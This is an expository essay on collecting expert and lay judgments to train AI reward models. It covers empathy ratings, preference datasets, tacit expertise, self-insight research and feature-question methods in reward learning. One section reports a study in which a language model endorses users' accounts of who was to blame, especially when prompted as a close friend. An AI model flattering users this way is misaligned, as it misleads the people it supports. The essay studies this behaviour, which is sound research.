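*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three communication experts and a group of crowd workers judged 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another responded. The people offering support were human, but chatbot developers need the same kind of judgments. Using four rating schemes, the annotators answered 21 questions, such as how far a reply validated the other person's emotions.

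The experts agreed with one another at a median weighted kappa of 0.58, a measure of agreement beyond chance that gives partial credit for near misses. The median between crowd workers and experts was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but 0.33 is the median of the 21 figures the paper lists.) Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter said, "we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but others saw it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or showing understanding.

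Crowd workers agreed with experts less than experts agreed with one another, even after the workers' ratings were averaged or, for one dataset, after the workers had an hour of training. Averaging would have reduced random error, so the workers probably shared a tendency to rate generously.

For one dataset, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had received the support. On six of the questions, which asked how understood or cared for a reply would make the recipient feel, the crowd matched the recipients better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Recipients are the best authority on how a reply makes them feel, so by this standard the crowd was more accurate. But Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowd workers may both rate generously out of politeness, which would make them agree even if the crowd had no insight into how recipients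 felt.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who was to blame. Recipients may not notice this behaviour. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend role produced more endorsement than the therapist role, though both were more soothing than the default.

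Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the answers, and 94 lay people coded the same 60 and 30 more, about three people per answer. Both counselling raters marked 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters also marked 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Lay people rated the friend and therapist answers almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A reward model trained on their helpfulness ratings would learn little about whether to avoid endorsement.

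Endorsement was hard for the trained raters as well. Their weighted kappa with each other was only 0.40, about the same as the 0.41 between the average lay rating and the average trained rating. The 30 instances also exclude every case where the trained raters disagreed, and those cases were probably harder. So lay people do miss endorsement, but some of the difficulty is that endorsement is hard to define.

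Experts and lay people sometimes agree where one might expect experts to differ. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists both rated AI answers above answers by licensed therapists on qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect. A developer comparing those answers would have reached the same result by asking either group.

### Preference data with separate labels

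Unlike most preference datasets, MultiPref records which votes came from experts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 10,461 comparisons with labels from 227 annotators. Two annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two crowd workers judged each pair of answers. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), they judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference separately. A developer can therefore check whether a crowd worker who preferred a false answer also thought it was true.

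Combining annotators' preferences can hide differences between experts and lay people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* replaces the usual majority label with the share of annotators who preferred each answer. This preserves a 2–2 split among two experts and two crowd workers, but the share is 50% both when the experts prefer A and the crowd workers prefer B and when each group is divided. Only the first case suggests that the annotators' training affected their judgments.

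Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at why annotators disagree in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset where three to five people rated each pair of answers. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They treated all four MultiPref annotators alike, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often experts disagreed with crowd workers.

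The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. The amount of detail contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%, and factual errors and other faults in the answers to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes.

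Reward models don't preserve the distinction between pairs of answers on which annotators agreed and pairs on which they disagreed. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, it gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 79% where annotators agreed and 80% where they disagreed. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to about 67% and 66%. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each answer was better at identifying the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

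Weak preferences may also explain some of the disagreement among annotators, but they can't explain all of it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues use agreement among annotators as one sign of how strong a preference is. Yet in 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, some annotators said one answer was significantly better while others said the same of the other answer.

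The figures for factual errors may be too low, because the classification is based on how the answers differ and not on why each person voted. One annotator may choose a long answer over a short one because they enjoy detail, while another may choose it because they cannot check either answer and assume that the longer one is more reliable. Either vote would look like a disagreement about detail, but the second annotator might change their mind after learning that the long answer was wrong.

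### Telling a mistake from a taste

Whether a vote is mistaken depends on what the judge was asked. One of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay judges asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences, were "so unbearably long." The complaint was a matter of taste if the judge was asked which passage was better written, but a mistake if the judge was asked which sounded more like Wallace, because it counted a resemblance as a fault.

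A lens model analysis can show that the weights a judge gives to cues are wrong only if there is an outcome to compare them with. Closeness to Wallace's style can be checked in a somewhat similar way, by comparing an imitation with his books. Writing quality has no agreed outcome, so experts' weights can differ from lay people's without either group being wrong.

As with the overlooked drug reaction, a developer can test whether a vote reflects a mistake or a preference by pointing out what the annotator may have missed and asking again. Someone who dislikes bullet points will probably still dislike them. The test can fail because annotators may change their vote out of deference, as some of the experts who saw an AI judge's explanation may have done. They may also keep a mistaken vote for reasons other than missing information. For example, learning that a cold was viral wouldn't have changed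 the mind of the participant in Bangalore who thought antibiotics would help anyway.

People, including experts, can also misjudge by their own standards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers in their study after telling them which passages were AI-written. One worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability" and chosen an easier passage over a more distinctive one. If so, the vote didn't reflect the writer's own taste, even though nobody else could have called it wrong.

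Some topics mix questions of fact and value. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Sommers and Furth-Matzkin gave the same questions about contracts to lay people and to legal professionals from elite law schools. Lay people tended to believe that courts would enforce terms that seemed unfair and that a person hadn't truly consented to. Lawyers are better placed to predict what a court will do, but lay opinion also counts on whether a term is fair, which is partly a question of values. When researchers put the same questions to eight AI models, most answered more like the lay people than the lawyers. Such answers could help a judge who wants to know how ordinary people understand a contract, but could mislead a user who wants to know whether to challenge one.

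### When experts should decide

The argument for using experts on factual questions is that lay people often err in the same direction, so adding more lay votes won't remove the error. The patients who rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate are a plausible example. The main argument against relying on experts is that they don't always check the facts. Fluent writing initially misled the Polish examiners, and the evaluators of drug advice disagreed about which answers contained errors. Experts' judgments about facts should generally be given more weight than lay people's, but an expert's impression shouldn't override a checked source.

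Users are better judges than experts of whether they understood an answer, and even an accurate answer can confuse them. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients gave physicians' answers an average of 2.10 for comprehension and 2.50 for trust. Experts gave the same answers 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision, with no variation, which suggests that the researchers fixed those scores as a reference point.

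One solution is to ask each group only about what it is well placed to judge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated 90 AI answers on criteria including accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten lay people rated how trustworthy, useful and easy to understand the answers were.

Emotional support is harder to judge because a reply can feel good and still do harm later. The argument for using experts is that lay people often missed endorsement and still rated the answers as equally helpful. But Chi, Ganesan and colleagues didn't measure how such answers affected the people who received them, and they point out that agreement can be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly. Counsellors may also rarely learn how a particular reply affected someone months later. Their training is a good reason to have them identify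 endorsement, but a weaker reason to rely on them for how much a reward model should penalise it.

The case for expert control is weakest on matters of taste. Trained readers agree with one another more than general readers do and give more detailed reasons, but those who attended similar programmes may agree because they learned the same preferences. General readers are also more like the people who buy most books.

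Trained readers are still worth listening to because they read more closely and may notice a model's clichés early. An annotator sees a cliché once, but a model may repeat it to millions of people, and readers who don't mind it now may tire of it. Marco and colleagues also cite research in which training on human preferences reduced a measure of models' linguistic originality by about 30%. None of this shows that general readers would eventually agree with trained readers, and nobody in these studies read enough AI prose to find out. A literary magazine would have good reason to follow the trained readers anyway, but a company whose users want stories that are easy to follow would do better to ask those users.

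## What experts know but cannot readily say

The trained readers in the fiction studies wrote longer explanations of their choices than the lay judges did, but those explanations weren't necessarily more accurate. Experts may leave out a cue they rely on, or name one that didn't affect their choice. Both problems matter to a developer who wants to ask experts which features are important instead of only collecting their votes.

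The first problem comes from tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we can know more than we can tell." *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people also sometimes tell more than they can know.

### Why knowledge stays tacit

Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has put it into words yet. The expert could describe it if someone asked the right question or pointed to the right thing.

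Some knowledge has become automatic through practice. A learner driver can recite the steps for changing gear, but someone who has driven for twenty years may have to watch their own feet to explain them. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, lists this as one reason researchers can underestimate experts, who may be unable to express their skill in terms the researchers understand.

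People can also show some things they can't describe. Slovic retells a story about a radiologist famous for his diagnoses. When someone asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a cancer that had spread, he replied, "Because it looks like it!" He could presumably have picked out many more such shadows, and students could have learned from them, even if nobody could ever say what the shadows had in common.

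In all of these cases, an interviewer may hear only "I just know". An explanation may therefore exist even when the expert doesn't give one.

### Explanations that miss the cause

In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

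Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by applying a general theory of what causes such choices, not by remembering how they decided. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons to prefer a stocking, but its place on a table is not. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people will describe their reasons accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and outsiders who hold the same theory should be able to describe those reasons just as well.

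Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions with a job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how much each detail had affected each rating. Because different participants read different versions, the researchers could compare these reports with the details' actual effects. The correlation between the two was 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much participants liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible she would be. Observers who had read only a summary of each detail were about as accurate as the participants on all four.

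Each of these correlations compares just five averages, so the three low ones could easily have come out differently with another set of details. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that participants did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that, for their own series of small studies, they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (Their predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no better than the participants' reports.)

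*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) challenges the usual reading of the stockings study on philosophical grounds, arguing that the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding. People can therefore be wrong about the cause without being wrong about the process. This argument may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a developer much, because a reward model learns from whatever influences people's choices, including causes they are unaware of.

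### Stated weights and inferred weights

Judgment analysis tests experts' self-knowledge more directly, because it compares the weights they say they gave each factor with the weights inferred from their judgments. Slovic had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies, each described by 11 factors. Each broker then divided 100 points among the factors according to how much he felt each had influenced him. Broker A's points were very close to the weights Slovic inferred from his ratings, while Broker B's were less accurate.

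The result depends on how one measures the inferred weights. Good near-term prospects raised Broker A's average rating by 2.17 points on a nine-point scale, and a rising quarterly earnings trend raised it by 1.49, so by this measure prospects mattered about one and a half times as much. But prospects accounted for about twice as much of the variance in his ratings as earnings did (33% versus 16%), because variance depends on the square of an effect. When Slovic used shares of variance as the inferred weights, neither broker's points matched them well.

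Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that studies of self-insight compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by a statistician and one by the person, and that either attempt can fail.

Broker A had chosen the 11 factors himself and given an elaborate reason for including each, but only six had a detectable effect on his ratings by themselves. Four more had a detectable effect only in combination with another factor, and the number of shares outstanding had none. Some of the combined effects may not be real, since 11 factors make 55 pairs and two or three of those would probably pass the statistical test by chance.

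Slovic showed Broker A graphs of three of these combinations and asked him to explain them. One showed that a high dividend yield had raised his ratings when profit margins were falling but lowered them when margins were rising. The broker replied that a good dividend makes up for poor earnings, but that a company with rising margins and a high dividend probably isn't putting enough money into growth. The graph may have helped him put tacit knowledge into words, or he may have made up a plausible story on the spot, as Nisbett and Wilson would suspect. Slovic could have tested this by showing him a false graph with the pattern reversed and seeing whether he explained it just as fluently.

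Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research on stated weights in 1971 and concluded that people had poor insight into their own judgments. Every study that allowed a comparison had found serious discrepancies between stated and inferred weights. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists or stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies had found at least some agreement, which they attributed to training. Clinicians learn in class which test scores indicate severe illness, so they could probably state those weights before seeing any cases.

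One suggested way to test whether experts know how they make decisions is to ask stockbrokers how much weight a colleague gives each factor. If a broker's answer about the colleague predicts the broker's own choices as well as the broker's answer about themselves does, the broker has shown knowledge of the profession's rules, not of their own thinking. If experts are reporting their profession's rules, the weights they state are most accurate where a developer could have found them in a textbook, and least accurate where experience has taught the expert something else.

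### When giving reasons changes the judgment

Asking people for reasons can also change their judgment. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The jams varied widely in quality. According to the methods journal JoVE, seven trained tasters had ranked them 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in a magazine test. Students who analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed with the experts less than students who only rated them.

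In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both exercises moved their choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. In the reward formula, the first exercise would change a person's weights and the second would narrow the gap in reward between the options.

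These students were not experts on jam, so the experiment doesn't show that a professional taster's judgment would suffer in the same way. Jam is also a matter of taste, so it isn't clearly a mistake that the students' ratings moved away from the experts'. But giving reasons changed their ratings, so a developer who wants both a vote and an explanation should probably collect the vote first.

### Evidence that people know their own weights

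People may know how they weigh information when making a judgment but be bad at expressing those weights as numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, therefore tested recognition as well as description. They showed people several weighting policies and asked them to pick out their own. People could often do this even when they had described their policy badly.

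*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* applied a similar test to 32 British family doctors. The doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among those of their colleagues. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones the researchers had inferred from their prescribing. A doctor who fails to recognise an inferred policy may therefore have trouble recognising any policy presented in this form.

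The strongest recent evidence for self-insight comes from lay people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the amount of traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

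About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82.

The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the participant's weights. The observers' estimates had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So the participants knew something about their own weights that observers couldn't infer from the choices, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's prediction.

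Morris and colleagues think that earlier studies underestimated how well people can describe their own choices, partly because those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together. Only 40% of their participants did so, and the others used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute. If a researcher fits the wrong formula to someone's choices, even an accurate self-report won't match it, which is the problem Rakow described.

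Still, Morris and colleagues made the task easier than most expert judgments. They gave participants a list of the attributes and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, so nobody had to discover that kitchen quality was affecting them. A physicist who works from a "before and after situation", or a shopper drawn to the right-hand end of a table, would first have to think of the cue. Accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and participants' ratings of their own insight didn't predict it. Developers therefore can't find annotators with good self-insight just by asking them.

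### Interviewing experts about particular cases

Klein and his colleagues designed an interview, the critical decision method, that doesn't ask for weights at all. It has four steps:

1. The expert chooses a real incident in which their experience made a difference, and tells the story from beginning to end.
2. The expert and the interviewer build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each moment. They mark the points at which the expert made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
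3. The interviewer returns to each of those points and asks what the expert saw, heard or felt, what they expected to happen next, and what else they considered doing.
4. The interviewer asks how the incident might have gone otherwise, and in particular what a novice would have missed or got wrong.

In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who cared for premature babies. Experienced nurses could sometimes tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back, but at first they couldn't say how. When the researchers asked them to recall particular cases, they described specific signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature.

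A few of these signs were the opposite of those in adults. In Klein's example, adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, but premature babies become less irritable. If a baby cries every time a nurse lifts it to be weighed, and one day it doesn't, an experienced nurse will worry.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory gives some reason to distrust such interviews, which may take place long after the incident. They expect reports to get worse with time, as people forget the cues that influenced them and fill the gaps with plausible ones. But they accept that people know more than observers do about what they sensed and paid attention to, and most of the questions in the critical decision method are about this. For example, a nurse can report from observation that a baby was quiet, but if she says that quietness accounts for 40% of her concern, she is offering a theory about her own thinking.

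The question about expectations is especially useful because people seldom mention things that didn't happen. Nisbett and Wilson list such non-events among the influences that people are likely to overlook. Someone asked only what they noticed could easily leave out that the baby didn't cry, or that the smoke at the plastics factory didn't turn white.

When experts describe a sign that isn't in the textbooks, they may have discovered something or they may be mistaken, and researchers can't tell which from interviews. Neonatal nurses do seem to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning, because they soon learn from blood tests whether they were right. But the interview starts from incidents in which experience made a difference, so false alarms will rarely come up. To find out how well a baby's quietness predicts infection, researchers would have to record it in many babies before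 the test results arrived, including babies who turned out to be healthy.

### How novices learned to sex chicks

Biederman and Shiffrar tested a cue for sexing chicks that they had obtained from an expert. Egg producers want to remove male chicks within a day of hatching, when the sexes look almost identical. Professional sexers open the chick's vent and look for about half a second at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. They can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that in many cases sexers claim to have no idea how they decide.

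In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), an expert chick sexer knew where to look, and Biederman and Shiffrar supplied the description. They used a published set of 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out what separated the males from the females. The researchers asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important area in each picture. Comparing the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outward in males and was flat or curved inward in females. They sketched the shapes for Carlson, who agreed that these were the signs.

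In a test of the description, 36 students and faculty members with no experience judged the pictures twice. Between the two attempts, half spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained how to find the bead and what shapes to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other half got no instruction, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72% on the same pictures.

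A minute's reading didn't make the novices better than the professionals at sexing live chicks. The pictures included many rare and difficult types, and a still picture removes some of the professionals' advantage because they can't vary the pressure on the bead and watch its shape change. All five professionals misjudged one female because the angle of the picture made an inward curve look like a bulge. The novices also hadn't learned to handle a chick, which takes a good deal of dexterity and a sensitive touch.

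The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the novices had acquired part of the professionals' skill. Before the instruction, novices and professionals mostly found different pictures hard. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards. The novices had begun to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, as one would expect if both groups were now using the same feature.

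The skill was tacit partly because of how people taught it. None of the sexers remembered seeing simple diagrams during training, and they had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but those words help only someone who knows which part of the picture they refer to.

An instruction sheet doesn't cover all of the skill. The sexers estimated that they needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and some then spent years learning rare types in which the usual shapes are hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that people recognise these types by other features, and suggest that an album of labelled pictures would speed up learning. They didn't test this. One successful case also can't show how often a tacit skill depends on a simple feature.

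### What votes can carry and what questions can bring out

An expert comparing options only has to make a judgment, so comparisons can capture skill that has become automatic and knowledge that the expert can show but not describe. A radiologist who can't put into words what a lesion looks like could still compare X-rays, and a reward model could learn from his choices. But the model can learn only from what is in the recorded case. A chick sexer's votes on live birds may depend on how the genital bead responded to pressure, and a model trained on photographs would not have that information.

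Comparisons also reflect influences that annotators would deny. If annotators tend to choose the answer on the right, asking them probably won't reveal the habit. A developer who shows each pair in both orders can measure the effect and cancel it out.

Votes are a slow way to learn about rare cues. In the survey behind the chick pictures, the rarest male type made up 0.58% of males, so 1,000 randomly chosen males would include about six. Bolger describes an extreme kind of rare cue. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's example, someone's habits may be a good guide to where they will go this evening, but not if they have just broken a leg. A reward model may not learn such an exception from a few examples among thousands of comparisons, but an expert can state it in a sentence if asked what would change their mind.

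Asking experts what a novice would have missed can also bring out cues that their votes between pairs of answers don't capture. If every medical answer in a dataset fails to ask what other drugs the patient takes, a physician's votes can't reflect that omission, because the answers don't differ on it. But the physician might mention it immediately when asked what a novice would have missed.

Asking experts how much weight they generally give each attribute seems to work best when someone has already listed the right attributes, as in the choices between homes, or when the experts learned the weights in training. To find a cue that isn't on any list, it is probably better to ask an expert to point to the important part of a particular case, or to say what they expected to happen. The answer is still a hypothesis, and Biederman and Shiffrar could test theirs in a few minutes because they knew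 the sex of every chick in the pictures.

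## How feature questions work in reward learning

Biederman and Shiffrar identified their chick-sexing cue from one expert's markings on a few pictures. A developer training a reward model needs a more routine procedure in which people answer many questions about features and each answer changes the learned weights by a definite amount. Researchers have developed such procedures mostly for robots, whose behaviour often depends on a short list of measurable features.

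Researchers use feature questions mainly because learning from comparisons is slow. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that each comparison carries little information. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, and it doesn't show which of the differences between them mattered.

### What a feature question can ask

Suppose a physician is comparing chatbot answers. A developer could ask about features in at least five ways:

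| Form | Example | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding feature | Which property decided your choice between these two answers? | Which feature contributed most in this pair |
| Relevance | Does the length of an answer matter? | Whether the weight is zero |
| Direction | Do you prefer the length of answer A or of answer B? | Whether the weight is positive or negative |
| Size | How much should a dangerous dose count, compared with a confusing sentence? | The ratio of two weights |
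| Missing feature | What matters here that isn't on the list? | A new feature, but not its weight |

The feature that decides a comparison depends on the two answers as well as on how much weight the person gives each feature. A physician who cares a lot about dangerous doses will still name a different feature if both answers recommend the same dose.

Many people find it hard to put a number on a weight. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes fixing most of the weights and letting the user adjust a few while looking at the resulting behaviour. The system treats the chosen numbers as evidence about what the user wants, not as the final weights. In the paper's example, Alice is setting up a program to buy flights. She sets penalties for price and layovers but forgets to penalise overnight flights, which she dislikes, because the program happens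 not to pick one during testing. The system can reveal the gap by asking her to choose between two sets of weights, one that leads the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that leads it to buy an $8 daytime flight. This works only because overnight flights were already on the system's list of features. The researchers tested the method only on simulated users.

### From an answer to a change in the weights

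Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, developed a way for a self-driving car to learn a passenger's preferred driving style using questions about features. The passenger watches two simulated drives through the same traffic, says which is better, and then picks the feature most responsible for that preference from a list of seven, including speed, distance from other cars and closeness to the centre of the lane. The reward is linear, as in the earlier examples.

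The system starts with many candidate sets of weights and gives each a probability. Together these probabilities are its belief. After each answer, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer, if the weights are w)

For the comparison, P(answer) comes from the Bradley-Terry rule. For the feature question, the probability that the person names feature f is

P(f) = exp(beta · wf · |df|) / sum over all features i of exp(beta · wi · |di|)

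Here df is the difference between the two drives on feature f, and the vertical bars mean only its size counts. People are therefore most likely to name a feature they care about and on which the drives differ a lot. This beta measures how reliably people name the right feature, and it can differ from the beta for comparisons.

For example, suppose there are two features and two candidate sets of weights, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each with probability 0.50. Drive A scores 1 higher than drive B on both features. Under either set of weights, A's reward is higher by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so both sets give the same probability that the passenger picks A. Whichever drive the passenger picks, each set's probability stays at 0.50.

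Now the passenger names feature 1. With a beta of 2.5, the probability of this answer under the first set of weights is

exp(2.5 × 0.8) / (exp(2.5 × 0.8) + exp(2.5 × 0.2)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82

Under the second set, the probability that the passenger names feature 1 is 0.18, so the belief in the first set rises from 0.50 to 0.82. If the passenger names feature 1 again for a similar pair, that belief rises to 0.95.

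A better comparison could have been as informative as the feature question. If A were better by 1 on feature 1 and worse by 1 on feature 2, the reward gap would be 0.6 under the first set of weights and −0.6 under the second. If beta were also 2.5 for comparisons, choosing A would move the belief in the first set to 0.82 as well. So the feature question helps most when the available pairs don't make people trade one feature off against another.

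Basu and colleagues combine the two answers by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes the answers are independent once the weights are known. Under this assumption, someone who picks the wrong drive by accident can still provide useful information by naming the right feature. But the assumption also allows pairs of answers that make no sense together, as when a passenger who likes speed chooses the slower drive and gives speed as the reason. The researchers mention an alternative that would rule this out.

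The formula for P(f) also handles features that people dislike poorly. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −0.8 and the drives differ by 1 on both features. The second feature matters more, but the formula gives only a 4% chance that the passenger names it, because its weight is negative. Using the weight's absolute value raises this to 68%. Basu and colleagues do take an absolute value in the formula they used to estimate beta, so the formula for P(f) may just be an imprecise way of writing the same model. With the absolute value, naming a feature doesn't show whether the passenger likes or dislikes it, so that has to be learned from the comparison.

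### Choosing the next question

The system doesn't ask its questions in random order. For each possible question, it predicts how likely each answer is under its current belief, and it picks the question expected to remove the most probability from the candidate weights. If pa is the predicted probability of answer a, this works out to

score = 1 − (sum over all answers of pa²)

The score is highest when the system can't predict the answer. In the first example, where A is better on both features, the passenger will choose A with probability 0.92, so the comparison alone scores only 0.14. Adding the feature question raises the score to 0.57, because the system can't predict which feature the passenger will name.

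An answer can also be unpredictable because the person has to guess. If the two drives are identical, both choices and both features are equally likely, and the score is 0.75, the highest possible with four combinations of answers. But the system would learn nothing from the answer, since every set of weights predicts the same guessing. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) instead looks for questions that people can answer easily and that should provide the most information about the weights. An information measure gives two identical drives a score of zero.

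### Simulated users and ten students

Basu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated passengers with 20 different sets of true weights. The system could ask up to 40 questions, chosen from a pool of about 7,000. When the simulated passengers never made mistakes, the combined questions produced more accurate weights than comparisons alone, and driving closer to what the passengers wanted.

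The combined questions also did better when passengers made mistakes. For this test, the researchers set the feature beta to 2.5, a cautious value, since a small pilot with real people had given an estimate of 3.8. But they used different comparison betas for the two methods, apparently higher for the combined questions, so some of the advantage in this test probably came from better comparisons.

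That choice was based on a surprising result from the pilot. The estimated beta for comparisons was 1.6 when people only made comparisons and 5.65 when they also answered feature questions. Thinking about features may have helped people compare, and most participants believed it did. But the combined method also chose pairs that differed on very few features, and such pairs are probably easier to judge.

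Beta may also have increased without people being more accurate. It measures reliability relative to the reward gap, so for a person who is right 90% of the time, beta is 2.2 divided by the gap, which is 1.6 for a typical gap of 1.37 and 5.65 for a gap of 0.39. The combined method tended to choose pairs with small overall differences, so smaller gaps could explain some of the increase.

In the main study, ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each type. The system learned one driving style from the comparisons alone and another from the combined questions. The students then watched both styles in ten new traffic situations and chose the second style 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for safety and efficiency.

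This is a good result for so few questions, but the two methods didn't require equal effort. Twenty combined questions produce 40 answers, and the researchers didn't report how long people took. Each method also chose its own pairs, so the study can't separate the value of the feature answers from the value of easier comparisons. It didn't compare experts with novices either, so it doesn't show whether experts benefit more. The researchers supplied all seven features, so the students never had to come up with one.

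### Asking which words matter

Researchers asked people about features before the method was used in reward learning. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) used relevance questions to train programs that sort documents by topic. People read a list of words and marked those likely to separate, for instance, articles about company earnings from other news. The program then multiplied its counts of the marked words by ten, which gave those words more influence on how it sorted documents.

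The researchers compared the words people marked with the 20 most useful words for each topic, calculated from a large set of labelled documents. On average, people found 65% of these 20 words, and 58% of the words they marked were on the list. A program that had learned from 50 labelled documents found 38%. People took about 3 seconds to mark a word and 14 seconds to label a document.

The feature answers helped most at the start. After seven labelled documents about earnings, the program's score on a 0-to-1 scale of accuracy was 0.73 with the marked words and 0.61 without them. After 22 documents, it was 0.86 compared with 0.80. (The researchers had collected people's answers beforehand and replayed them, so nobody trained the program live.)

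Most of these people considered themselves non-experts. One had no finance background and often confused articles about earnings with articles about acquisitions, but she found 14 of the 20 useful words and wrongly marked only five others. A person can apparently recognise a relevant feature without being able to judge a whole case. The same seemed true of the novices in the physics study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser.

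But the non-experts had gaps in their knowledge. One didn't mark "ct" as useful because she didn't know it stood for cents, and realised this only when she later read the documents. People with little prior knowledge generally found marking words very hard. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) developed this approach into a tool that learns from labels on both words and documents quickly enough for interactive use.

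### Learning from what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combine questions about direction and relevance. In their main task, people choose between mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. They say which mushroom is better overall, which has the better colour, which has the better shape, and so on. They also describe the features that mattered to their choice.

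The system then assumes that features the person didn't mention made no difference. If someone prefers mushroom A and mentions only its smell, they should still prefer it after the two mushrooms swap colours. The system adds that swapped pair to the training data with the same label. When two mushrooms differ on all six features and the person mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination creates 31 extra pairs.

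This is efficient, but a person may leave out a feature that matters. Suppose someone's weights on four features are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and A is better than B by 1 on all of them. If they mention only the first feature, the system will swap A's and B's values on the other three. After weighting, A is then ahead by 2 on the first feature and behind by 3 on the rest, so the person would now prefer B, but the system still labels A as the winner. Experts may be especially likely to cause this error, because some of the cues they use are tacit, so they won't mention them.

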